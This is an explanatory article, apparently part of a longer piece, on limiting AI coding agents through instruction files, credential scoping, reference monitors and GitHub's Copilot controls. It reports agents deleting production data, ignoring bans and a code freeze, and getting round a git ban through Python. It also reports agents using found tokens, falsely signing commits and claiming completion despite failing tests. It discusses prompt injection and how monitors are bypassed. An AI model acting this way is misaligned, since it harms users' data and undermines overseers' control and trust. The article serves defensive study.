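# Repository-level controls on AI coding agents, compared with written instructions and with safety systems in other automated industries

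## What a coding agent can change, and where limits on it can be placed

An AI coding agent is a language model, run in a loop with tools, that reads and edits code, runs commands and proposes changes to a software project. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. People who deploy these agents can limit them by giving the model written rules, or by setting up its environment so that a forbidden action fails even if the agent attempts it. Designers of chemical plants, industrial machines and trading systems have long faced a similar choice between operating procedures and devices that physically or electronically block a dangerous step.

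### From a request to running software

Suppose a company sells subscriptions online and its invoices show the wrong tax. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the fault.

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes it input, carries out its tool calls and applies permission rules. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool ("edit this file", "run this command") and its arguments. *EPISTEME* (2026), a proposal for making agents declare the purpose of each command, describes the division of labour as "The model decides; the harness acts." The harness sends the result of each call back to the model, and the loop continues until the model produces a response without a tool call.

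The agent first reads the repository, the shared store of the project's code and its history. It often finds an instruction file there, a text file on how agents should behave, with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It then opens a branch, a separate line of changes, so that the main branch, from which the company builds its product, stays unchanged. It edits the tax calculation, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. The original Codex of May 2025 already worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), each agent had its own cloud container, loaded with the user's code and cut off from the internet, and ran tests repeatedly until they passed.

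When the tests pass, the agent pushes the branch to the service that hosts the repository and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the service keeps separate from the main code until someone accepts it. Automatic tests run again on the service's machines. A reviewer reads the change and merges it into the main branch. The new code is then deployed, often automatically, to production, the servers and databases that customers use.

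Tests, review and deployment can each serve as a gate, a point that a change cannot pass until a stated condition holds. The condition must hold for the version of the code being merged or deployed. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, points out that a correct test result may belong to the wrong commit (a saved version of the code) and that a genuine approval may cover an earlier version. Koch therefore wants the authorisation rechecked immediately before the merge or deployment takes effect.

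These controls protect the main branch, but an agent may run commands for hours without review before a pull request exists. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its coding models, warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask commands that delete files or overwrite the project's history. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a post on a personal blog, collects complaints from users of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One user reported losing nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task, and another reported losing a production database. According to the post, all such users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. These second-hand anecdotes don't show how often such losses occur, but the damage they describe happened on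 the user's machine and in a live database, with no pull request involved.

The other way an agent can cause harm early is through credentials. A developer's laptop usually holds passwords, keys and access tokens, and Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) observe in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent running there has the developer's own permissions. If one of those tokens gives access to the production database, the agent can delete data with a single request that never passes through the repository. The software company PocketOS lost production data when an agent used a credential of this sort. Pushing a branch can also have effects before anyone reviews it, because automatic tests run the branch's code on another machine, sometimes with other credentials.

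### One rule in three places

A limit on the agent can be part of the model's training, the text the model reads, or the environment. The rule "never delete production data" can go in any of the three, but it works differently in each.

Training turns the rule into a habit. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made mid-task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further improvement in such habits, based on tests in simulated workplace applications (email, browsing, project management, sales) with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without any written policy, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and the newer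 GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%.

OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A model with no failures in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. A model's habits also depend on its recognizing the situation it is in. A model that would never knowingly delete production data can still delete it if it mistakes the database for a test copy.

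If the rule is a line in an instruction file, anyone on the team can easily write or change it. The harness places the line in the model's input along with the request, the code and the output of earlier commands. Such instructions do affect what models do. In the same workplace tests, OpenAI also gave the models a written confirmation policy on when to stop and ask for approval. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol did something unwanted fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra, which had less room to improve, went from 3.4% to 3.0% overall. Its rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is probably noise.

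Written instructions work, but agents do not always follow them. Vyskočil and colleagues describe from experience agents that disobey an instruction, apologise, and soon disobey it again. They did not measure this behaviour, and controlled experiments on instruction files give firmer figures.

The third version of the rule is an environment control, a limit that software, hardware or people outside the model enforce. An administrator gives the agent an account on the production database that can read rows but not delete them. If the model sends a delete command, the database server checks the account's rights and refuses, whether the model misread the name of the database, forgot the rule or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The set of actions that a key or token permits is its credential scope. Keeping that scope narrow applies the principle of least privilege, that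 each user or program should have the minimum access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle in 1975, and Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) restates it.

Limiting the credential also leaves gaps. An account without the right to delete may still have the right to update, and an agent that overwrites every row with blanks destroys the data as completely as deletion would. A narrow token also achieves little if a broad one is stored in a file beside it. Terok, the open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built, runs the agent in a container and keeps the real secrets outside, where a proxy inserts them into outgoing requests. This protects a key from theft, but the agent can still use whatever powers the key carries. Some tasks also require deletion, such as erasing a customer's records at their request, and the database server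 cannot distinguish these deletions from unwanted ones.

Developers of agents disagree about which place for limits matters most. OpenAI calls alignment, the work of giving the model good dispositions, its "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues that training and prompts improve a model's judgements but do not constrain its actions. Fokou bypassed the model and fed 280 hostile test cases directly into an external validator, which blocked all but three (98.9%). Prompt rules would block none of these cases, but only because the test is designed on the assumption that the model has already failed. The result therefore shows what the validator catches but not how often models fail.

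The two positions are partly compatible. Training and written instructions reduce how often things go wrong, including in ways nobody thought to list. Restricting an agent's credentials limits how much of one listed harm it can do. When that harm is irreversible and easy to name, such as deleting customer data, this limit is worth more than further reducing an already low failure rate. But restricting credentials can't enforce a rule like "do not make the code harder to read".

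### The reference monitor

Computer security has had standard criteria for a good environment control since Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to attack it. Older defences kept outsiders out but didn't protect against someone with legitimate access who could run arbitrary code, a description that also fits a coding agent.

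Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- The check must run every time, with no path around it.
- The check must be tamper-proof.
- The check must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day with a respectable design, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. On tampering, Anderson notes only that a number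 of attempts to break into the system had succeeded.

Researchers now build monitors of this type for agents. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a monitor handles tool calls. When the model issues a call, the monitor suspends it, works out the state that would result, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the call and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise, the tool runs.

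How much a monitor can detect depends on the level at which it checks the agent's actions. One that reads the text of commands may detect only that the agent is about to run a Python script. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on the `git` command by calling Git's functions from Python. *AgentBouncer* (2026) moves the check down to system calls, the requests by which any program asks the operating system to open a file or a connection. At that level, the monitor can recognize a deletion regardless of how the agent wrote the command.

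An instruction file falls well short of Anderson's standard. No separate step compares an action with the rule, and an agent with write access to the repository may be able to edit the file. The file is short, but someone would have to verify the model that interprets it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) adds that a rule in the prompt reaches the model through the same input as the untrusted data it should control, so the data can override the rule. On this account, the check must be outside the model and must also cover every path. Using a second model as a monitor does not fully solve the problem, because the monitor reads text that the first model controls. It therefore lacks full independence, which requires that a safeguard not fail from the same cause as the thing it guards against.

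Environment controls rarely meet the size condition either, because modern operating systems and code-hosting services are far larger than GCOS III. Many harnesses also let a user approve running a command outside the sandbox, which suspends the check. Under Anderson's rule, whatever runs while the monitor is off counts as part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. For coding agents, this makes the developer who approves the command part of that apparatus.

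### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that even a perfect monitor can enforce only safety properties, which state that some "bad thing" never happens. The proof covers every mechanism that monitors a program step by step and halts it when it is about to break a policy. Such a mechanism can use information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or might have done instead.

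The word "safety" has a technical meaning here. Write $\Gamma$ for the set of acceptable runs and $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

In words, every unacceptable run has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation $\tau$ can make it acceptable again.

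A monitor can enforce the rule "never push to main". A run breaks this rule at its first push to the main branch, and nothing the agent does later undoes the violation. The monitor can block that push and allow every other step without recording earlier steps or interpreting the code. A monitor can also enforce rules that require some memory. Schneider's example forbids sending a message after reading a file, so the monitor only has to record whether a read has occurred. A coding team could use the same kind of rule to cut off network access once an agent has opened customer data.

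A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the code is correct." While the agent works, no finite stretch of its behaviour shows whether the code will be correct, because a line that is wrong now may be fixed later. Waiting until the merge does not help, since correctness depends on what the finished program would do on every possible input, and a monitor of the agent observes none of those runs. Compilers and theorem provers can analyse all of a program's runs from its text, which is why Schneider excludes them from his class of enforcement mechanisms. Some correctness requirements are also not safety properties. For example, "Every customer who pays eventually receives an invoice" has no moment of violation, because the invoice might still come. A monitor can block a wrong action after a payment, but it cannot make the program send the invoice.

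In practice, teams enforce a substitute, such as the rule that no commit enters main unless the test suite has passed on it and a second person has approved it. This rule is a safety property, and a hosting service can enforce it without exception. The service can then guarantee that the tests ran and that someone approved the commit, but it doesn't check whether the tests were any good or whether the reviewer read the change.

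"Never delete production data" is also a safety property, but Schneider warns that a monitor can enforce such a rule only if its definition of the forbidden step covers every way of taking that step, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Ways to delete production data include a delete command, a blanket overwrite, and a request to the cloud provider to remove the disk. The monitor must also be able to stop what it watches. "Restore service within ten minutes" is a safety property too, since it is definitely violated once ten minutes pass without service, but no monitor can enforce it by halting the agent, because time continues to pass.

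Schneider's result covers monitors that must immediately allow an action or halt the program. A monitor that can hold an action back and release it later can enforce strictly more policies. *Kairos* (2026) applies this to agents by staging their effects and validating them before they become final. A pull request works in much the same way, at the speed of human review. The agent completes its change, and the hosting service keeps it out of the main branch until tests and a reviewer have provided information that wasn't available when the agent started. A delete command sent to a live database normally runs immediately, so the decision has to be made earlier, when someone chooses which credential the agent will hold.

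## Instruction files: how far coding agents follow written rules

A rule in an instruction file has an effect only if the model applies it at the right moment. Projects keep such rules mainly in two files in the repository's top folder: AGENTS.md, an open format that many coding agents share, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents follow such rules.

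### How the file reaches the model

The harness loads the file when a session starts, so the agent does not have to look for it. According to McMillan (2026), *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md in the top folder, adds CLAUDE.md files from subfolders when the agent works there, and loads any other files named in import lines. It did not load AGENTS.md by default at the time of McMillan's experiment, but Anthropic added support for it on 18 September 2026.

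Many projects also keep rules in their contributing guidelines or on a documentation website, as they did before coding agents existed. A human newcomer usually knows to look there, but these rules reach the model only if the agent opens the page.

McMillan points out that even when the harness has loaded a rule, the agent can break it without anyone noticing unless the project has other tooling to catch the violation.

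### What projects write in these files

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of the 22,854 public GitHub repositories that had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from users) on 16 October 2026 and a change in the previous 90 days. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the top folder. Among the 89 most-starred repositories, the share was 59.6%. Projects with both files usually write their rules in AGENTS.md and make CLAUDE.md a pointer to it.

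The median project has 818 words of instructions for its agents, and one in ten has more than 3,000. On average, just over half of the statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or list commands. The most common specific rule, found in about half of the projects, is to verify work before declaring it done. More than three quarters of projects prohibit something. Among files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbid the agent to weaken a test to make it pass. About three quarters of all directives are given without a reason, so the model has little guidance in cases the author did not foresee.

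Agents also help write these files. Of the 106,279 commits that changed them, 24.5% carry a coding agent's signature. The signature does not show which lines the agent wrote, and a person may have requested and read every such edit. Still, agents in these projects edit their own rules as part of ordinary work, so the files are not tamper-proof.

Zarzycki used language models to sort 341,852 statements and then checked a small sample by hand. The manual and model labels matched in 82–83% of cases on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but in only 43–50% on its subject. The figures on what the rules are about are therefore rough.

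### Compliance in real projects

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared projects' rules with the commits that agents made while those rules were in force. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex from 268 repositories. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the 6,552 that it classed as explicit, concrete enough to act on, and checkable from the changed files. "Run the linter before committing" fails the last condition because the changed files do not show whether the agent ran the linter, a program that checks code style.

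To measure compliance, a second model wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair obeyed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script, written independently, gave largely the same results. They accepted a script for 4,123 instructions (62.9%). Only 2,053 of those instructions had at least one commit that changed a relevant type of file.

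On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Small samples explain some of this split, because the median instruction had only three relevant commits and about a quarter had just one. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either every time or never. A team that sees an agent obey a few rules has therefore learned little about whether it will obey the rest.

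Many of the scripts were faulty. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and judged that 71.3% of them tested the instruction correctly. The most common error was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as the requirement. Such a script can fail every commit even when the agent follows the rule, so agents may have obeyed some of the rules in the "never" group. Scripts could also be too lenient, and 62.3% of those accepted reported compliance for a commit that had nothing to do with the instruction. The researchers filtered out irrelevant commits by file type, which is a coarse method. They could not determine which of the two errors was larger. The study also provides little evidence on security, since only 18 security rules reached the final stage.

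An agent that already names things in a certain style will comply with a rule that requires that style, so high compliance does not show that the rule had any effect. Voria and colleagues did not run the same agents without the rules for comparison.

### The same agent with and without the rule

McMillan made that comparison with a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The instruction file told Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the agent wrote the comment in none of 524 functions. With a 250-line file that had the rule near the top, it wrote the comment in 67.7% of 529 functions. The file had a clear effect, but the agent still left out a trivial, unambiguous line about a third of the time.

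The full experiment had 1,650 sessions, most of which varied the form of the instruction file. Compliance was 60.0% with a file of 25 lines and 64.0% with one of 500. It was 67.7% with the rule at the top and 61.8% with the rule at the bottom, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Splitting the instructions over several files had no detectable effect. Compliance was also about the same with a contradictory second file that forbade comments inside function bodies (64.1%) as without it (63.7%). The data favour there being no effect of file size or contradictions. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed an effect of less than about six percentage points. These results give little support to the common advice to shorten the file or move the important rule to one end.

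The coding task mattered more than the file's form. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page, but in only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell during a session. The odds of compliance (the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying) fell by 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance, or odds of 4 to 1, would drop to about 69% after ten more functions. The actual decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

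Most of the sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same file, the newer Opus 4.7 complied in 82.0% of functions. This result may reflect a better model or the different version of Claude Code it ran in.

### Rules that the agent has to look for

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow the rules in project documentation. They extracted 823 mandatory rules from the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects and had a model write a small program to check each one. Agents built from four models and two harnesses then worked through 500 tasks, from bug report to finished pull request. The prompt included the web address of the rules and an instruction to consult them before starting.

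Agents followed 51.8% to 63.8% of the applicable rules, depending on the model and harness. Their code fixed the fault in 74.6% to 94.4% of tasks, so an agent can pass the tests while breaking many of the project's rules. Agents tried to fetch the rules in only 28.9% of runs and obtained some of their text in only 12.6%.

The researchers then placed the rules in a local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, but compliance rose by only about 8.75 percentage points on average. The gain depended on the kind of rule. Compliance with commit conventions rose from roughly 60% to nearly 90% once the agents had the text. These conventions differ arbitrarily between projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one. Compliance with rules on coding style barely changed from 84%, because models already tend to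 write that way. Compliance with rules on AI contributions, such as a requirement to disclose which AI tools helped, rose from 15–21% to only 27–31%.

The checking programs in this study were better than those of Voria and colleagues. Human reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150, but almost two thirds of all the programs only approximate the rule they check.

### Disclosure, verification and restraint

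Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, looked more closely at the rules that open-source projects have adopted for AI contributions. They gave four agents 106 issues (reported faults) from 49 repositories. Each issue tested one of four rules:

- refuse to contribute, because the project bans AI contributions
- disclose the use of AI truthfully
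- run the project's required checks before submitting
- hand a certain step over to a human

At first, the agents received no hint that a policy existed. Excluding AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically, they opened the file containing the relevant policy in 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then tried adding either a one-sentence reminder of the policy or the exact rule to AGENTS.md. Finally, when an agent had broken a rule without a hint, they sent it a message naming the violated clause and asking for a correction.

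The table gives the percentage of runs that complied. The feedback rows combine runs that complied unaided with runs that the agent corrected after the message.

| Type of rule | What the agent was given | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (in OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (in Codex) | GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | Sonnet 4.6 (in Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Unaided | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| | Rule quoted | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
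| | After feedback | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Run required checks | Unaided | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
| | Rule quoted | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| | After feedback | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Refuse banned work | Unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Rule quoted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | After feedback | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Hand step to a human | Unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | After feedback | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quoting the disclosure rule helped three of the four agents, but quoting the rule about checks helped none. The agents ran the checks reliably only after they received the feedback message. Some disclosures were false because GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude. The researchers counted this as a violation, which explains why GPT-5.3-Codex stayed at 55% even after feedback.

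Bans were far less effective. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents never refuse to contribute to a project with a ban, but their detailed results include a few exceptions. GPT-5.5 refused in one of 30 runs with the reminder and in three of 30 with the ban quoted. After feedback, Sonnet withdrew its contribution in seven of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The results on handing a step to a human come from only nine or ten runs per agent. Replit's agent also ignored an explicit code freeze.

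A ban conflicts with the user's request to fix the fault, and a model may reasonably give that request more weight than a file in the repository. This can only be part of the explanation, because the feedback message, a direct request for a withdrawal, arrived in the session itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily add steps to their work but resist undoing them, perhaps because training rewards them for finishing tasks and never for stopping. They advise projects that need their bans followed to enforce them outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the merge.

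### A rules file beside a gate

None of these experiments compared a written rule with an environment control. Dhuri (2026) set out to make that comparison in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, and published the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the first run. Such preregistration stops a researcher from choosing the measure after seeing the results.

Dhuri's rules file had 278 words on matters such as money, time, passwords and access to data. Four agents worked on small web applications with this file, with no file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Claude Code worked on 20 applications, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on about 12 each. Dhuri wrote tests for every task and kept them where the agents could not read them. All agents ran without permission prompts, the requests for approval that a harness normally shows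 the user before a risky action.

A second part tested three of the agents (all but Gemini CLI) with four temptations: a way around a service that had refused them, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in material they would read, and a recommendation to install a made-up software package. For each task, a line covering the temptation was added to the rules file. The first three temptations also had a gate, a filter between the agent and a mock service that blocked and logged any request on a fixed list. The gate had no model inside it.

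Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. OpenCode with DeepSeek made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in 60 steps. If the steps are independent trials, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

The experiment does not show whether the rules file changes how often agents get past the three boundaries that the gate guarded. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the file, both behind the gate and without it, but a mistake in the launch script put the gate in front of all these runs. Dhuri discovered this only on 12 November, more than two weeks after the runs. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate. In 7 of those 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the mock service, which rejected the request in three of the seven.

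Dhuri designed the temptations and could list every forbidden request in advance, so the gate's perfect record isn't a finding about agents either. A team protecting a real system has to work out that list itself, and the gate will let through any forbidden request that isn't on it.

One secondary measure suggests that the rules file did influence an agent's behavior. In the tasks with a destructive shortcut, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file for these tasks prohibited using credentials the agent had not been given. With that file, no found token reached the service in any of the five runs, although the gate blocked one attempt to use one. Five runs per condition are too few to establish whether the rules file caused the difference.

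On the ordinary coding tasks, the rules file greatly lowered the pass rate of one agent, Codex CLI. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' results changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Across matched pairs of runs, the average loss was 7.7 points with Codex CLI included and 1.3 without it.

The cause was a conflict, which Dhuri had not planned, between two lines of the file. One line required an idempotency key for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment. The key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The other line required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI wrote code that required keys where the task had not mentioned them, and the hidden tests failed because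 they never supplied one.

Codex CLI's reading was defensible, because the file also had a rule to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The agent's own tests passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The applications were so small that one misreading could make most of a test suite fail, and the loss came from only six of them. Better wording of the line would probably have prevented the loss. But the other three agents had read the line as Dhuri intended, so testing the file with any one of them would not have revealed the problem.

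Dhuri's checking programs flagged 31 possible bugs, and all 31 were false alarms. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that the file improved the code, since there were no real bugs of those kinds to prevent in any condition.

### Where written instructions do well

In Dhuri's experiment, the rules file added only 3 cents to the 78 cents that Claude Code spent on an average three-step task. Other evidence on running costs is mixed. Voria and colleagues cite one study in which agents finished 28.6% faster in projects with an AGENTS.md file, and another in which such files raised costs by about 20%.

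Written instructions can also express judgements that no monitor can enforce, such as "write code that a newcomer can follow". More than half of the 14,902 candidate instructions in the study by Voria and colleagues were implicit, not concrete enough to act on, or impossible to check from the files. The alternatives to putting such guidance in text are training the model, which most teams cannot do, and human review, which takes far more time.

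The right sentence can greatly change an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's written confirmation policy more than halved how often GPT-5.6 Sol did something unwanted. Dhuri describes a larger effect in an experiment by Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu, who gave Claude Code and Codex CLI instruction files that no longer matched the project's code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

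The same experiment shows that following an outdated instruction file can do harm. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI changed code that was already in the project so that it agreed with the outdated file, and in 17 of these cases the tests then failed. A team that relies on an instruction file therefore has to keep it correct, and the agent may still not follow it.

Compliance may have been 90% in one experiment and 60% in another because the instructions demanded different things of the agent. Xu and Wu's files specified which of two ways to write the code, a choice the agent had to make anyway. McMillan's instruction added a task, a comment that the agent had to remember to include for every function. The bans that Yang and colleagues tested required the agent to abandon its task. Agents seem to follow the first kind of instruction most reliably and the third kind least reliably, although no experiment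 has compared the three directly. A ban on deleting data is closest to the third kind whenever deletion looks like the quickest way to finish.

### Turning instructions into checks

Software can also enforce some of the rules in an instruction file. ContextCov, a system by Reshabh Sharma, compiles the rules in AGENTS.md into executable checks that run outside the model. Dhuri reports that it reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. That gain of 21 percentage points is far larger than any difference McMillan found from changing a file's length or layout, though the two experiments used different rules and tasks.

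Compilation works only for rules that a program can check. Dang and colleagues started with 1,759 rules and ended with 823 checking programs after dropping rules that were optional, outside a contributor's control or impossible to verify from the agent's work. A compiled check can also be wrong. When Voria and colleagues used faulty scripts to measure compliance, the errors distorted a statistic. In a gate, the same scripts would block correct work or let violations through every time the same case came up. Voria and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review each generated check before a project uses it for enforcement.

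## GitHub's limits on its Copilot cloud agent

Yang and colleagues advised projects to enforce their bans outside the agent. GitHub can do this more thoroughly than most companies because it hosts the repositories and sells an agent that works in them. A user gives a task to Copilot cloud agent (called Copilot coding agent until early 2026), for example by mentioning the agent in a comment. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent has its own temporary environment, where it can read and change the code and run tests. It delivers the result as a draft pull request.

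### The built-in limits

GitHub lists each of the agent's limits with the risk it addresses. Only people with write access, the right to change the repository's code, can start the agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. Without these limits, any stranger could give instructions to an agent on a public project. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from what users submit, because an attacker could hide instructions there. The filter does not remove visible instructions, so a developer should read a stranger's bug report before assigning it to the agent.

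The agent can push to only one branch. This is normally a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`, or the branch of an existing pull request if someone calls the agent there. If the agent misunderstands its task, it can spoil that branch but cannot overwrite main. GitHub's *Application card*, a summary of its agents' abilities and limits, adds that the agent cannot access other repositories. It also does not receive the passwords and keys that the project's automated workflows use, so administrators have to give it any secrets separately.

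The agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. The person who asked for the change cannot approve it either. Otherwise a developer could have the agent write some code, approve it as if a colleague had written it, and satisfy a one-approval rule alone. The ban on requesters approving has no effect in repositories that don't require approvals, where the same person can request a change and merge it.

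The project's automated workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a person with write access clicks a button. These workflows are scripts, usually for testing or deployment, that GitHub's Actions service runs when something happens in the repository. They may have access to powerful tokens that the agent's code could misuse. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the agent to an outside contributor to an open-source project.

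A firewall limits the agent's internet access to a list of approved hosts, which makes it harder for a mistake or a malicious instruction to leak the code. The agent also signs its commits cryptographically. The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Each commit names the requester as co-author and links to the log of the agent's session. These records help a team find out afterwards who asked for a change and how the agent made it, but they don't stop the agent from doing anything.

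GitHub also scans the agent's code for security flaws, leaked secrets and vulnerable dependencies, and a second AI product, Copilot code review, comments on it. The agent tries to fix any problems before it hands over the work. Unresolved findings don't block a merge unless the team adds a rule for that.

### Rules that apply to everyone

Administrators can create a protected branch by putting conditions on it. They can also write a ruleset, a named set of conditions that can cover many branches and repositories. GitHub applies rulesets to Copilot just as it does to human developers. As a minimum for important branches, GitHub recommends requiring a pull request with at least one approval and blocking force pushes, which can overwrite a branch's history. Repository administrators can add to their enterprise's rules but cannot override them.

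A ruleset can include required checks, which are automated tests that must pass on a commit before anyone can merge it. A file named CODEOWNERS lists the people or teams responsible for particular paths in the repository. When a pull request changes one of those paths, GitHub asks the owners for a review, and a ruleset can make their approval mandatory. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a newer rule that can require several approvals from one team. In its example, any change to authentication files needs two reviews from the security team.

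A team can also require approval after the merge. It lists people who must approve each deployment to a deployment environment, which is a named destination for finished code, such as "production". The workflow pauses before it deploys, and it cannot read that environment's secrets until someone on the list approves.

### One pull request, gate by gate

Suppose the subscription company wants its website to log customers out after 30 idle minutes. A developer with write access assigns the task to the agent. The agent changes the login code in `auth/`. It also edits `.github/workflows/test.yml`, the workflow file that runs the tests, because the feature needs an extra test.

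The agent first pushes both changes to its own branch, where the rules for main do not apply. The company could have stopped the push with a push ruleset, which GitHub offers for private and internal repositories on its Enterprise Cloud plan. Such a ruleset can reject any push that changes workflow files, whatever the branch. It would also block these pushes from the company's developers unless the company exempted them.

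The agent then opens a draft pull request, and the workflows don't run until someone with write access clicks to approve them. That person should first read the change to `test.yml`, because the tests will run from the edited file. If an attacker had tricked the agent into adding a line that sends a secret to an outside server, approving the workflows would run that line. The approver can be the developer who requested the feature and wants to see it finished.

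After the click, the required check must pass. But the pull request edits the file that defines this check, so the agent could make it pass by deleting the failing test. To prevent this, the company can require a workflow stored in a different repository, where the agent can't edit it.

A person now marks the pull request as ready for review. CODEOWNERS assigns `auth/` to the security team and `.github/` to the platform team, so one member of each team must approve. The requester's approval does not count, even if that developer belongs to one of the teams.

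When a reviewer asks for a correction, the agent pushes another commit. Earlier approvals stay valid unless the company has chosen to dismiss stale ones. With that option on, GitHub records the exact changes each reviewer approved and cancels the approval if a later push alters them. A reviewer's request for changes also blocks the merge, but anyone with write access can dismiss the request if the reviewer is unavailable.

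Finally, a person merges the pull request. The deployment workflow starts and pauses at the production environment until a listed approver lets it continue.

### Who can switch the controls off

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. Many of the agent's limits are GitHub settings, which administrators can change but the agent cannot alter through a pull request. The table shows the defaults as of late 2026.

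| Control | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the cloud agent | Off for Business and Enterprise plans, on for individual paid plans | Enterprise or organisation administrators; individual subscribers |
| Click before workflows run | Required | Repository administrators |
| Security scans of the agent's code | On | Repository administrators |
| Firewall | On | Repository administrators, unless the organisation fixes the setting |
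| Copilot's reviews count as approvals | No | Repository administrators, if the enterprise and organisation allow it |

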